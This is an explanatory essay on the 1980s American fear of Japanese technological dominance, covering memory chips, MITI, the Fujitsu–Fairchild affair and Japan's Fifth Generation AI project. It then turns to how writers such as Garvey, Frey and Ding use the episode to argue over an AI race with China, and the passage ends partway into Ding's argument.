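# The 1980s American Alarm over Japanese Technology as a Precedent for the AI Race with China

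## What did Americans fear from Japan in the 1980s, and how did the fear end?

The Japan alarm was the American fear, from about 1979 to the early 1990s, that Japan would take the lead in technology and the economy. It started with cars, steel and television sets and moved on to memory chips and computers. It reached artificial intelligence (AI) through the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme that ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build parallel computers for reasoning with knowledge. Japan did not overtake the United States, and by the end of the 1990s few Americans still expected it to. Some writers now cite the episode as a reason to doubt warnings about an AI race with China, while others answer that China is a different sort of rival.

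### A book of lessons

In 1979 Ezra Vogel, a Harvard sociologist who studied East Asia, published *Japan as Number One: Lessons for America*. Vogel called Japan number one because he thought it handled many of the problems of a modern society better than other countries did, not because of the size of its economy, which was then about half that of the United States. After an opening chapter called *A Mirror for America*, the book covers in turn how the Japanese gather knowledge, their civil service, politics, large companies, schools, welfare and crime control, much of which has little to do with industry.

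In *Japan as Number One: Lessons for America*, Vogel used Japan to get Americans' attention rather than to applaud it, as Kurihara (2009) points out in *Revisiting the Vogelian Japan as Number One*. Americans, in Vogel's view, "find it difficult to assume the posture of the student". Tetsuo Najita, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1980, thought its first pages expressed more worry about American weakness than admiration for Japan.

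Within a year the lesson had become a warning, partly through Vogel himself. In a letter answering Najita in The New York Review of Books that April, he protested that he had never told Americans to imitate Japan. But he also described the United States as going the way of England. He put Japanese industrial production at three-fourths of the American level and forecast that, on current trends, Japan would pass the United States in absolute terms in the mid-1980s. In October, in *Challenge from Japan*, Vogel (1980) went further and announced the "disturbing conclusion" that Japan was already surpassing the United States as a modern industrial power. He saw no reason to dispute economists who expected Japan to grow two or three times as fast as the United States over the next several years. He again denied that he wanted Americans to imitate Japan, said he did not mean simply to sound an alarm,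 and asked for a government better able to plan and coordinate.

Many years later, in Japan Today's *The path Japan should take*, Vogel said he had written the book with Japan's low crime, good public schools and able officials in mind, not because he thought its economy would be the biggest. That is a fair account of the book, but it fits the two 1980 pieces less well, because they forecast industrial output and others could repeat those forecasts without the lessons.

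### Why the fear was reasonable

Americans had recently seen Japan overtake them in several major industries. According to Okimoto's *The Japanese Challenge in High Technology*, the American share of world steel production fell from about a quarter around 1960 to 14 percent in 1980, while Japan's rose to 15.5 percent. Over the same period, the American share of car production fell from over half to 21 percent, while Japan's rose to 30 percent. The American share of colour television production fell from nearly 90 percent a few years after 1960 to under 30 percent in 1980, while Japan's rose to over 50 percent. Okimoto, writing in the mid-1980s, asked whether the same thing would happen in high technology, and thought the outcome was still open in most fields.

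It seemed to be happening already in chips. The main concern was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the mass-produced chip that holds the data a computer is working on. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) puts the Japanese share of the world DRAM market at 76 percent. Some counts from the time were starker. *The Fairchild Deal* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported a rise from 5 to 90 percent in four years. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel advising the Pentagon, found that American "merchant" producers, which sell their chips to other firms, had fallen from nearly all of the market for the most advanced DRAMs to less than 5 percent.

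The merchant figures leave out companies such as IBM and AT&T, which made chips for their own machines. The claim that Japan passed the United States in chips in 1986, which caused much distress at the time, depends on that omission. The board estimated that among merchant producers of all integrated circuits, Japan's share that year was slightly over 45 percent and the American share slightly under 45 percent. With in-house producers included, the United States still led by 50 percent to 39.

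Estimates of Japan's technical standing were in some ways more worrying than its market share, which can come from low prices alone. A federal interagency group, cited by Ding, judged that between 1980 and 1987 the United States lost the lead to Japan in more than 75 percent of critical semiconductor technologies. In 1990 the US Department of Commerce projected that the country would trail Japan in most of twelve emerging technologies before 2000. The American trade balance with Japan in computers also went from a surplus in 1980 to a deficit of $6 billion in 1988, and in 1990 Japan's share of world computer production passed the American share. In consumer electronics, American firms lost world market share in 35 of 37 product categories between 1984 and 1990.

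### MITI and the business groups

Many Americans attributed these gains to a system rather than to good companies. They saw the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) at its centre. MITI directed Japan's industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries or technologies. According to Education About Asia's *The Japanese Economy in US Eyes*, Japanese officials in the 1950s and 1960s picked industries they expected to win in world markets and gave them cheap loans and scarce foreign currency. They also used tariffs and quotas to keep imports out while the firms learned, and meant to withdraw this protection later.

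By the 1980s joint research was an important part of how Japan competed in chips. The Defense Science Board's task force described companies sharing work on basic technology, often coordinated by MITI or the telephone company NTT, and then competing fiercely over the products. The other main explanation for Japan's success was the *keiretsu*, large business groups that bound manufacturers, banks and trading partners together. A chip maker with a big parent had customers within its group, could borrow cheaply, and could absorb early losses to win a market and keep building plants in bad years. From 1970 to 1985 Japanese chip firms spent about 35 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with about 20 percent for American merchant firms.

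It is unclear how much of this was MITI's doing. Okimoto noted that consumer electronics, one of Japan's greatest successes, had grown largely outside the ministry's plans. Officials could make a technology a priority and subsidise research on it, but they could not ensure that private firms would sell the result successfully, and protection sometimes weakened the incentive to innovate. Few Americans saw MITI's role as so limited. Prospect's *US-China trade relations* (2019) describes how many in the West attributed "superhuman powers" to the ministry.

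In the late 1980s a group of American writers known as the revisionists developed the stronger view into a general theory. They argued that Japan practised a different kind of capitalism, in which officials, bankers and executives steered capital to drive foreign competitors out of one sector after another. According to the Cato Institute's summary, they thought negotiating over rules with such a country was useless and wanted agreements that fixed results, together with some Japanese-style industrial policy at home. One business professor proposed merging IBM, Citicorp and Intel into an American *keiretsu*. The historian M. J. Heale remarks in *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009) that leading revisionists, among them Clyde Prestowitz and James Fallows, mainly wanted Americans to restructure their own economy. Like Vogel's book, theirs offered advice to Americans but had covers that presented Japan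 as a threat. Prestowitz's subtitle, for example, was *How We Allowed Japan to Take the Lead*.

### From trade to security

American military planners relied on better weapons to offset the Soviet forces' larger numbers. Better weapons needed better electronics, which needed better chips. In its February 1987 report, the Defense Science Board's task force under Norman Augustine argued that only high-volume production kept a country at the front of chip technology, and that only the commercial market could support such volumes. If American firms lost the mass market, the armed forces would soon depend on foreigners for their best chips.

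The task force was warning about future dependence. Its covering memorandum called current dependence "modest", though in some of the newest systems up to several tens of percent of the chips had been made, or at least packaged and tested, abroad. The task force accepted imported parts as long as American firms could replace them in time. It feared that the firms would lose that ability, and that chip technology would move to places where the Soviet Union could get it more easily. Pentagon purchases made up less than 10 percent of world chip sales, too little to sustain an industry, so the task force asked the Pentagon to support a manufacturing consortium with about $200 million a year as part of a larger programme. McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, agreed that the dependence was a danger but thought the Pentagon was the wrong body to rescue the industry.

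While the task force was finishing its work, the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu made an offer for Fairchild Semiconductor. Much of Silicon Valley descended from Fairchild, where Robert Noyce had developed the first practical integrated circuit. By 1986 the company was losing money, and its president, Donald Brooks, went to Fujitsu for a rescue. They agreed on a price of about $200 million. In March 1987 the Commerce Secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, publicly opposed the sale, and five days later Fujitsu withdrew.

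The Reagan administration split over Fujitsu's proposed purchase of Fairchild. The Treasury, the State Department and nearly all the administration's economists defended open investment. The Commerce Department, the trade negotiators and part of the Pentagon wanted to stop the purchase. One official told the Los Angeles Times that national security was a "red herring", and there was a good case for that view. Fairchild worked directly on no classified projects, no defence contractor relied on it alone, and a French-controlled firm, Schlumberger, had owned it since 1979. The opponents had a stronger argument about Cray Research, whose supercomputers the National Security Agency used. Cray bought a type of very fast chip from both Fairchild and Fujitsu, which also built supercomputers. The purchase would have left Cray relying on a competitor for those chips.

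The government had no clear legal power to block the purchase. Congress created that power in 1988 with the Exon-Florio provision. According to a later White House statement, the provision lets the president block a foreign takeover if there is credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security.

A second affair did involve the Soviet Union. In 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines earlier in the decade, with control equipment from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. The sale broke the Western allies' shared export rules, and American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. That July several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer on the steps of the Capitol. The choice of brand suggests that they were angry partly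 about the submarines, though Prospect attributes the scene to anger over trade. *Fairchild and Fujitsu Confront National Security*, by Navarro, Ramirez and Ryan, discusses the Toshiba sales alongside the Fairchild bid and the Exon-Florio provision.

Daniels and Krige (2019), in *The Fight Over High-Tech Supremacy Isn't New*, describe how concern about Soviet theft of Western technology had by then merged with concern about Japanese competition. Critics of Japan came to argue that security depended on both military preparedness and dominating the markets for technologies with civilian and military uses. On that view, losing the memory chip market to Japan was a military setback, even though Japan was an ally that the United States defended.

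In a 1990 New York Times poll that Ding cites, 58 percent of Americans considered Japan's economic power a greater threat to American security than the Soviet Union's military power. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989, so the result reflects a shrinking fear of the Soviet Union as well as a growing fear of Japan.

### The part played by race

Heale calls the episode a "Yellow Peril" scare, after the old racist notion that the peoples of East Asia threatened the West. He argues that economic anxiety contributed to the scare but is not enough to explain it, and he stresses Reagan's economic policies, party politics, a "media war" and the end of the Cold War. Politicians and journalists, then, had their own reasons to draw on an existing racial idea. Some people objected at the time. Heale cites a 1989 Wall Street Journal article headed "Yellow Peril Reinfects America" and 1987 press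 reports of a wave of violence against Asians in the United States.

The subject had come up at the start, when Vogel, in his 1980 letter, called Najita an "American nisei specialist" (*nisei* are the American-born children of Japanese immigrants). Najita replied that he did not see why ethnicity should qualify scholarly criticism.

The Fairchild case shows how hard it is to isolate the racial element. Officials had settled their security concerns about a French-controlled owner, Schlumberger, in 1979, but fought a Japanese one, Fujitsu, in 1986. Commercial rivalry also helps explain this apparent double standard. Schlumberger was an oil-services company, while Fujitsu was a direct competitor that American officials had found guilty of selling chips at 60 percent below fair value. Suspicion of the Japanese and the commercial grievance were both reasons to oppose Fujitsu, so the people involved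 had little need to distinguish between them.

### What the government did about chips

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed a semiconductor agreement. Japan promised to stop dumping (selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make) and to open its own market to foreign chips. In return, the United States suspended its pending trade cases. To enforce the ban on dumping, the US Department of Commerce calculated a minimum price for each Japanese producer from that company's costs. A confidential side letter recorded the expectation that foreign firms would reach about 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

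In April 1987 President Reagan declared that Japan was not keeping the agreement and imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, mainly computers, television sets and power tools.

The same year, fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), a consortium to improve chipmaking methods and equipment. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year for the first five years, and the member companies matched it.

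### The decline in numbers

American anxiety was still high in 1992, when Michael Crichton's thriller *Rising Sun* presented Japanese business as a form of war, but Japan's boom had already ended. By the late 1990s the main index of Japanese share prices had fallen to about 40 percent of its peak, and commercial land prices to about a third of theirs. Thirty years after Vogel's book, the Economist article *Japan as number one* described how fearful "Japan bashing" had given way to sniggering and then to indifference.

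Vogel's 1980 forecast was not foolish. Japan nearly matched the United States in manufacturing in the early 1990s, when each had around 20 percent of world output. By 2010 Japan's share had fallen to around 10 percent, while the American share was still about 20 percent. Broader measures also show Japan coming close and then falling back.

| Japan as a percentage of the US level | Around 1990 | Late 2000s | Source |
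|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 81 (1990) | 73 (2007) | Ding |
| Income per head at market exchange rates | 111 (1989) | 83 (2008) | Kurihara |
| Total factor productivity | about 95 (1991) | 83 (2009) | Ding |

The two income series differ because market exchange rates don't reflect what money buys in each country. Corrected for prices, Kurihara's figure for 2008 falls to about 72 percent, close to Ding's figure for 2007. Anyone who compared incomes at market exchange rates in 1989 would have concluded that the Japanese were already richer than the Americans.

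Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces per combined unit of labour and capital. In Japan it grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991, and by 0.2 percent a year in the 1990s.

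## What was the Fifth Generation project, and was the alarm about it justified?

MITI presented its plans for the Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, when Japanese firms were already gaining on American ones in memory chips. Engineers distinguished four earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips with very large numbers of circuits. The fifth generation was supposed to go beyond these by reasoning as well as calculating.

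### The plan and its cost

A MITI committee began planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gave American readers an account of the project's rationale by Koichi Furukawa, one of its researchers. According to Furukawa, Japanese computer technology had caught up with the rest of the world's, so another national project to catch up made little sense, and MITI wanted risky, original research that would also count as a contribution to world science.

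In 1982 the ministry and the computer companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory, had conceived the project. He borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading Japanese computer makers for three years at a time. By 1992 the institute had about 200 researchers, including some foreign visitors (Michard, 1992).

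MITI spent about ¥54 billion on the project over 11 years: roughly ¥8 billion in the first three years, ¥22 billion in the next four and ¥25 billion in the last four. The project was planned for ten years, but the ministry added another for evaluation and improvements. Some accounts say it ended in 1994 because they include a two-year follow-up, which the FGCS Digital Archive lists separately.

The dollar figures vary more, mainly because the yen roughly doubled against the dollar during the project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts ¥54.15 billion to $416.5 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the same sum would be about $220 million. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the funding at $500 million, which is somewhat high.

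### The bet on logic programming

An ordinary program lists steps for the computer to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof of whatever the user asks. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, which grew out of work by Alain Colmerauer in France and Robert Kowalski in Britain. Its first version dates from 1972, according to Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*. A very small Prolog program, with a question for it to answer, looks like this:

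```
parent(ann, bob).  parent(bob, cal).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
?- grandparent(ann, W).
```

The top line holds two facts: Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Cal. The middle line is a rule. The capital letters are variables and `:-` means "if", so X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The last line is a query for Ann's grandchild.

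To answer, Prolog matches the question with the rule, putting Ann in place of X. It then has two conditions to prove. It looks for a child of Ann and finds Bob, then looks for a child of Bob and finds Cal, so the answer is Cal. If Bob had no children, Prolog would go back and look for another child of Ann. Each step is a logical inference. ICOT's planners wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

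They thought this style of programming would suit parallel hardware because the facts and rules mostly don't specify the order of the work. If Ann had five children, five processors could search for her grandchildren at once, each looking for the children of one child. Where several rules might answer a question, separate processors could try them all at the same time. In an ordinary language, the programmer would usually have to divide up the work by hand. Logic programming therefore seemed to serve both of the project's aims, reasoning with knowledge and parallel processing.

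Prolog itself turned out to be a poor fit. It normally tries rules from top to bottom and conditions from left to right, and Furukawa called its lack of concurrency (the ability to describe simultaneous processes) a "serious problem". Kazunori Ueda therefore designed a new logic language, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1. In a language of this type, each rule begins with a test. Once a rule passes, the machine commits to it and drops the others, so processors don't have to keep track of alternatives that other processors have abandoned. But this also removed the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning, so programmers who needed it had to write their own.

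The hardware went through a similar change. ICOT first built a workstation for an extended version of Prolog, then a series of parallel inference machines, which linked many processors and ran KL1. It produced five models, including one with 512 processors and one with 256, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

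### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, was the leading American promoter of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, often as rules. MITI's planners had consulted him, and he gave an invited speech at the Tokyo conference, praised the project and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, he then returned home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

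In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing land and raw materials as the source of national wealth, so Japan, which had few natural resources, had to dominate the computer industry and build a new "knowledge industry" on top of it. They saw the Fifth Generation project as Japan's way of doing this, and warned that if it succeeded, Japan would become the world's dominant industrial power and the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to respond with a large, concentrated project of its own, which they called essential to national defence.

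The argument depended on two forecasts: that knowledge-based programs would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that a government project could get Japan there first. John McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, doubted both. McCarthy, also at Stanford, had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and visited ICOT. He called building parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt it would succeed. He was much less hopeful about the project's larger goals, because neither the level of intelligence nor the applications were clearly defined. Some goals, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

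McCarthy's own field was common-sense reasoning. When he asked at ICOT who was working on it, he was told "no-one". He thought the problem probably didn't suit people whom computer companies had lent to ICOT for three years.

McCarthy also disliked the tone of the debate. He wrote that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their colleagues and governments, in "apocalyptic language" that suggested only one country's computer industry could survive. In the notes at the end of his draft, he wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death." He still wanted the United States to fund research, but on the basis of proposals from researchers themselves. He thought an Apollo-style programme would be a disaster because its managers would cut whatever lay outside the plan, even though nobody could know which research would matter.

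Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was even harsher in a review that Garvey describes. He pointed out that leading American researchers had made nearly the same claims for their own machines in 1958 and had said the goals were close at hand.

### The result in 1992

McCarthy was right about the hardware. Bibel (1992) confirmed in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the project reached 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of its target range. Some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. The most striking result came from a program for proving mathematical theorems, which solved an open problem in three hours on 256 processors. Stickel (1992) estimated in *Report on ICOT* that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month.

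But the machines had no commercial future. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) says that most foreign researchers regarded the lack of competitive hardware as the project's main failure. Carl Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) says that Japanese companies refused to turn the machines into products. Hewitt is a critic of ICOT's approach to logic programming, but nobody seems to dispute this. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few customers needed a special machine. ICOT gave its software away, but most of it needed ICOT's own hardware to run properly, and much of the follow-up project was spent moving it to standard computers.

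McCarthy was also right about the goals for intelligence. ICOT demonstrated programs for legal reasoning, circuit design, genetics and language, but they did not amount to general common sense. *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (Michard, 1992) considered the programs high quality but thought that other groups had done similar work on ordinary computers.

The project's defenders reply that foreigners judged it by the wrong goals. Bibel thought the public had mistaken a long-range vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, argues that American visitors looked for the concerns of American AI research and did not notice that the Japanese had others. This defense has some merit, since the formal targets were a prototype and its speed. But MITI had chosen those targets as a step toward computers that could process knowledge,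 so it is reasonable to ask how far the project got toward that goal.

The 1992 evaluations also need to be read with some care, because many of the evaluators worked on logic programming themselves. Shapiro, who was one of them, joked in *Report* (1992) that the evaluation workshop resembled "a well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with speaker after speaker praising the project and asking for ICOT to continue. Bibel also admired the project, so his judgment that its economic impact was "probably close to zero" carries some weight, although he expected the impact to grow.

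Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecasts did worse than McCarthy's. Expert systems found thousands of uses but did not take over computing. As for Japan's lead, Feigenbaum himself chaired an American panel that visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S* reports the panel's finding that the United States still led in the quality and quantity of basic research on expert systems, while Japan had pulled ahead in the quality of applied research. Japan had also drawn level in applications, relative to the size of its economy, and their number was growing faster than in the United States. One Japanese maker of modular houses had invested about $3.5 million in expert systems and estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year.

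So the fear of Japanese competence had some basis, but it was directed at the wrong institution. Feigenbaum credited Japan's progress in applications largely to big companies such as Hitachi and Fujitsu, which sold expert-system software and helped customers use it. Americans had a reason to take a MITI project seriously, since the ministry had often coordinated the joint research behind Japan's success in chips, but the Fifth Generation project had no plans for commercial products.

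In the book's defence, it warned only that America would fall behind unless it made a matching effort, and America did make one. The American lead in 1992 therefore doesn't refute the warning by itself. The evidence against it is that ICOT never produced the commercial advantage that the American effort was supposed to match, and that American work on expert systems also ran into trouble.

### What the other countries built

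The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. Its managers hoped to develop faster chips, parallel computers and AI together and combine them in three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. All three needed expert systems far beyond any that existed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the initiative, reports that existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second.

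The initiative delivered its hardware but not its expert systems. Adding rules made the systems harder to manage, and no one found a practical way to write down human knowledge on the scale required. By 1987 DARPA was preparing to end its main contracts for general-purpose expert-system software. The self-driving vehicles were slow, and small changes in the road or scenery disrupted their navigation. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised".

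DARPA's money did help to show that computers with thousands of processors could work and find buyers. It also supported a service that made experimental chips for researchers for a few hundred dollars each, and it advanced speech recognition. According to Roland and Shiman, a logistics planner called DART, used in the 1991 Gulf War, saved the Pentagon more than the whole initiative had cost. That would be a remarkable return, though DARPA's own director made a similar and even larger claim. On the whole, the American programme, like ICOT, did useful work on parallel computing but failed to reach its goals for AI. The American work had more influence, partly because it was less tied to one programming language.

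Thirteen American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, under Admiral Bobby Inman. They were more likely responding to the Japanese project itself than to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, as Garvey presents it, because they had begun organising MCC in 1982, before the book came out. McCarthy welcomed MCC because industry would pay for basic research that only the federal government had been funding. In MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, researchers tried to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, a problem McCarthy had found neglected in Tokyo. Cyc later became a separate company, but it did not give computers general common sense either.

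Britain's Alvey Programme, which Garvey puts at $500 million, paid companies and universities to do research together. It strengthened their ties but could not rescue the British computer industry. Japanese competition did reach Britain, but it came from a seller of conventional computers, Fujitsu, which in 1990 bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. The European Community's ESPRIT programme was larger than Alvey, at $1.5 billion over five years.

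Each of these programmes gave AI researchers money they would otherwise have struggled to get. Feigenbaum later said that the book "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing and had won over congressional staff. He also stood to gain. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Edward A. Feigenbaum*, he founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, the firms that held DARPA's contracts for general-purpose expert systems. This does not show that he was insincere, and his panel's 1993 report gave a balanced picture of Japan, which a mere salesman would have had little reason to write. But many of the people best able to judge the Japanese project would profit if others feared it. One participant at a Strategic Computing conference already considered the initiative a success because "we've got the money," a remark Garvey quotes from Roland and Shiman.

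### Garvey's lessons from the first AI arms race

Colin Garvey's *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) gives the episode the name in its title. Its central lesson is about how AI researchers raise money. They won funding with promises in the late 1950s and lost much of it in the early 1970s after failing to keep them. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum then appealed to the threat from Japan instead. Funders who no longer believed that Americans would soon build intelligent machines might still pay out of fear that the Japanese would.

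Garvey also complains of a double standard. Once Japan's economy had faltered, American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation project a failure, and many claimed they had expected it to fail. Garvey writes that none of them judged the Western programmes as strictly. That claim goes too far, since Roland and Shiman's history, which Garvey cites, is quite severe about Strategic Computing. But the complaint does fit the popular memory, in which only the Japanese project failed.

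In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, an article in the Pacific Historical Review, Garvey calls the project the first large national AI programme free of military influence and corporate profit motives, and says that American experts recast an open, international effort as an economic threat. "Free of corporate profit motives" is generous, since the computer companies helped to found ICOT and supplied its engineers. But ICOT published its results and welcomed foreign researchers, and other governments could have treated it as a partner. Garvey therefore concludes that the race came from the choices of governments, officials, companies and individuals, and that technology did not force it on them.

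Garvey has since applied the same reasoning to China. In the 2020 Stanford HAI interview *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey*, he objected to the argument that Americans have "no choice" but to defeat China in AI, and predicted that a long contest would become a race to the bottom. But he had written in 2018 that the Chinese challenge, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it", because China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

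## How is the Japanese case used to argue that alarm about China and AI is exaggerated?

Garvey used the Fifth Generation project to argue that people choose their technology races. Other writers draw a simpler lesson from the Japan alarm, that Americans were wrong to expect Japan to overtake them and so may be wrong about China too. The strength of this argument depends on why Japan did not overtake the United States, and these writers give different reasons, some of which conflict. Carl Benedikt Frey and Jeffrey Ding write about AI, but most of the others discuss China's economy or American attitudes to China and leave readers to apply the point to AI.

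### The same words about another country

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, opens *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (The Diplomat, May 2026) with a passage that the columnist Jack Anderson wrote about Japan in 1988, changing only the names to make it about China. The altered passage warns of China's "economic conquest of America" and describes the Chinese as a nation of engineers and producers and Americans as a nation of lawyers and consumers. Daum calls the fit "almost eerie", especially since he sees "huge differences" between Japan and China.

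Adam Thierer similarly argued in 2021, in the Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, that newer book titles had simply replaced "Japan" with "China". He noted that Clyde Prestowitz, one of the revisionists of the 1980s, now had a book about China. Thierer was mainly arguing against a $250 billion industrial policy bill that had just passed the Senate, so he also described some of MITI's failures. For example, it supported an analogue standard for high-definition television, which Japan had to abandon by 1994 when the digital format favoured by American developers prevailed. But he also said that China's human rights abuses, authoritarian government and military ambitions make it "a far more serious threat" than Japan ever was.

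Responsible Statecraft's *Remember when Japan was going to take over the world?* goes further and suggests that the rivalry with China "may soon fade away", as the rivalry with Japan did. The essay concedes that fears of Japan were less military than fears of China, but argues that the perceived threat from China is still mainly economic. None of the three pieces is about Chinese AI.

Daum's trick shows that a reader who finds Anderson's passage convincing about China is responding to a familiar story, because the passage was about Japan. Anderson admitted that he could not prove the Japanese had planned a conquest, and offered whispers and "knowing looks" instead. If Americans talk this way about any Asian country that does well in manufacturing, their talk is poor evidence that the country is dangerous.

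The similarity between warnings about Japan and warnings about China is poor evidence that China is harmless. Someone who warned in 1890 that the United States would overtake British industry might have sounded much like Anderson, and would have been right. Even the alarm about Japan was partly right, since Japanese firms did take most of the DRAM market. To argue that China will also fall short, one needs a reason why Japan did and some evidence that the same reason applies to China. The Responsible Statecraft essay at least attempts this by listing many Chinese problems, including debt, an ageing population and a housing bubble, but it does not say which of them would matter for technology.

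### Catching up and inventing

In the 2020 Foreign Affairs essay *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine learning researcher Michael Osborne argued that China's chances of overtaking the United States in AI looked worse than Japan's chances of dominating computers had looked in the 1980s.

Frey and Osborne first disputed the common belief that China's huge stock of data would decide the AI race. They argued that data from one field rarely help in another; surveillance footage, for example, does little for drug discovery. They also thought that AI needed to learn from less data. DeepMind's AlphaGo had played many millions of games against itself before it beat a human champion at Go, and small changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. In their view, AI still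 needed a radical innovation comparable to James Watt's improvement of the steam engine, and China's abundant data might even lead it to stick with the wrong methods.

A country behind the technological frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented. A government can plan much of that adoption, but it can't plan invention in the same way. Frey and Osborne pointed out that the Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all narrowed the gap with the United States through state-led programmes of catching up, but none closed it. China had the further handicap of censorship and enforced conformity, and they cited research that links attitudes favouring conformity and obedience with less disruptive innovation. None of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 came from China. They reasoned that if Japan could not overtake the United States without these handicaps, China was even less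 likely to do so.

They did not think an American victory was certain, because China could change course and limits on immigration to the United States could damage American innovation. If the United States did lose its lead, they expected the reason to be that it had copied China's support for national champions.

Frey and Osborne's argument has two weak points. It assumes that AI could not get much further without a breakthrough in learning from less data. If existing methods kept improving with more data and computing power, a country good at catching up could stay close to the front. The argument also assumes that Japan failed because it could not invent. But Ding cites a study of patents from 1963 to 1999, weighted by how often later patents cited them, in which Japan ranked second only to the United States. Japanese companies also created the digital camera and hybrid car industries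 after 1990. If Japan was fairly inventive and still stagnated, something else held it back.

Frey shifted his emphasis five years later in *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025), also in Foreign Affairs. He wrote that forecasts of American decline had failed because the United States excelled at the start of the computer age, "not because Japan stumbled". He still thought Japan was better at refining than at inventing, but he now attributed this to its business groups, which helped member companies cooperate but made it hard for outsiders to enter a market.

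American antitrust law, by contrast, helped open markets to new companies. Under pressure from the government, IBM began to separate its software business from its hardware in 1968, which created a market that companies such as Microsoft could enter. The break-up of AT&T in 1984 opened telecommunications just as the internet was emerging. Frey counts 2,271 American antitrust cases over a period in which Japan brought six criminal prosecutions. The comparison probably exaggerates a real difference, because the American figure covers antitrust cases in general and the Japanese figure covers only criminal prosecutions. American firms also moved production to Taiwan and China, which eroded Japan's cost advantage and let the American firms concentrate on design and software.

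Frey also says that the United States did not beat Japan with tariff walls or national champions. But it tried something close to both with the 1986 semiconductor agreement, the 1987 tariffs and funding for SEMATECH. His claim therefore depends on these measures having mattered less than competition. That is plausible for software, which none of them addressed, but less obvious for chips.

The 2025 essay is more careful about China than the 2020 one. Frey credits China's growth to local governments that competed for investment and tried out policies, and thinks that centralisation under Beijing is now stifling both. But he lists AI among the sectors where China does best, because competition there is fierce. In 2020 he and Osborne described China's leading AI companies as copies of American ones. He also writes that "China is not Japan", citing its larger market, heavier state support and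 the higher security stakes.

If, as this version holds, the United States won because of its own actions, Japan's failure to overtake it gives little reason to expect China to fail too, unless the United States can repeat what it did. Frey doubts that it is trying to. He criticizes weak antitrust enforcement, start-ups that sell themselves to large companies, and President Trump's deal-by-deal interventions in firms such as Intel and Nvidia.

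### Ding's argument from diffusion

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has given the most detailed explanation of why Japan failed to overtake the United States, and his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies it directly to AI. He wants to replace the older theory that a country gains economic leadership by dominating a leading sector, which is a new, fast-growing industry. Cotton textiles are often said to have played this role for Britain. As Ding explains the older theory in an interview with The Wire China, a country that is first with a new product can export it at monopoly profits until others learn to make it. If it reinvests those profits, its whole economy should grow faster.

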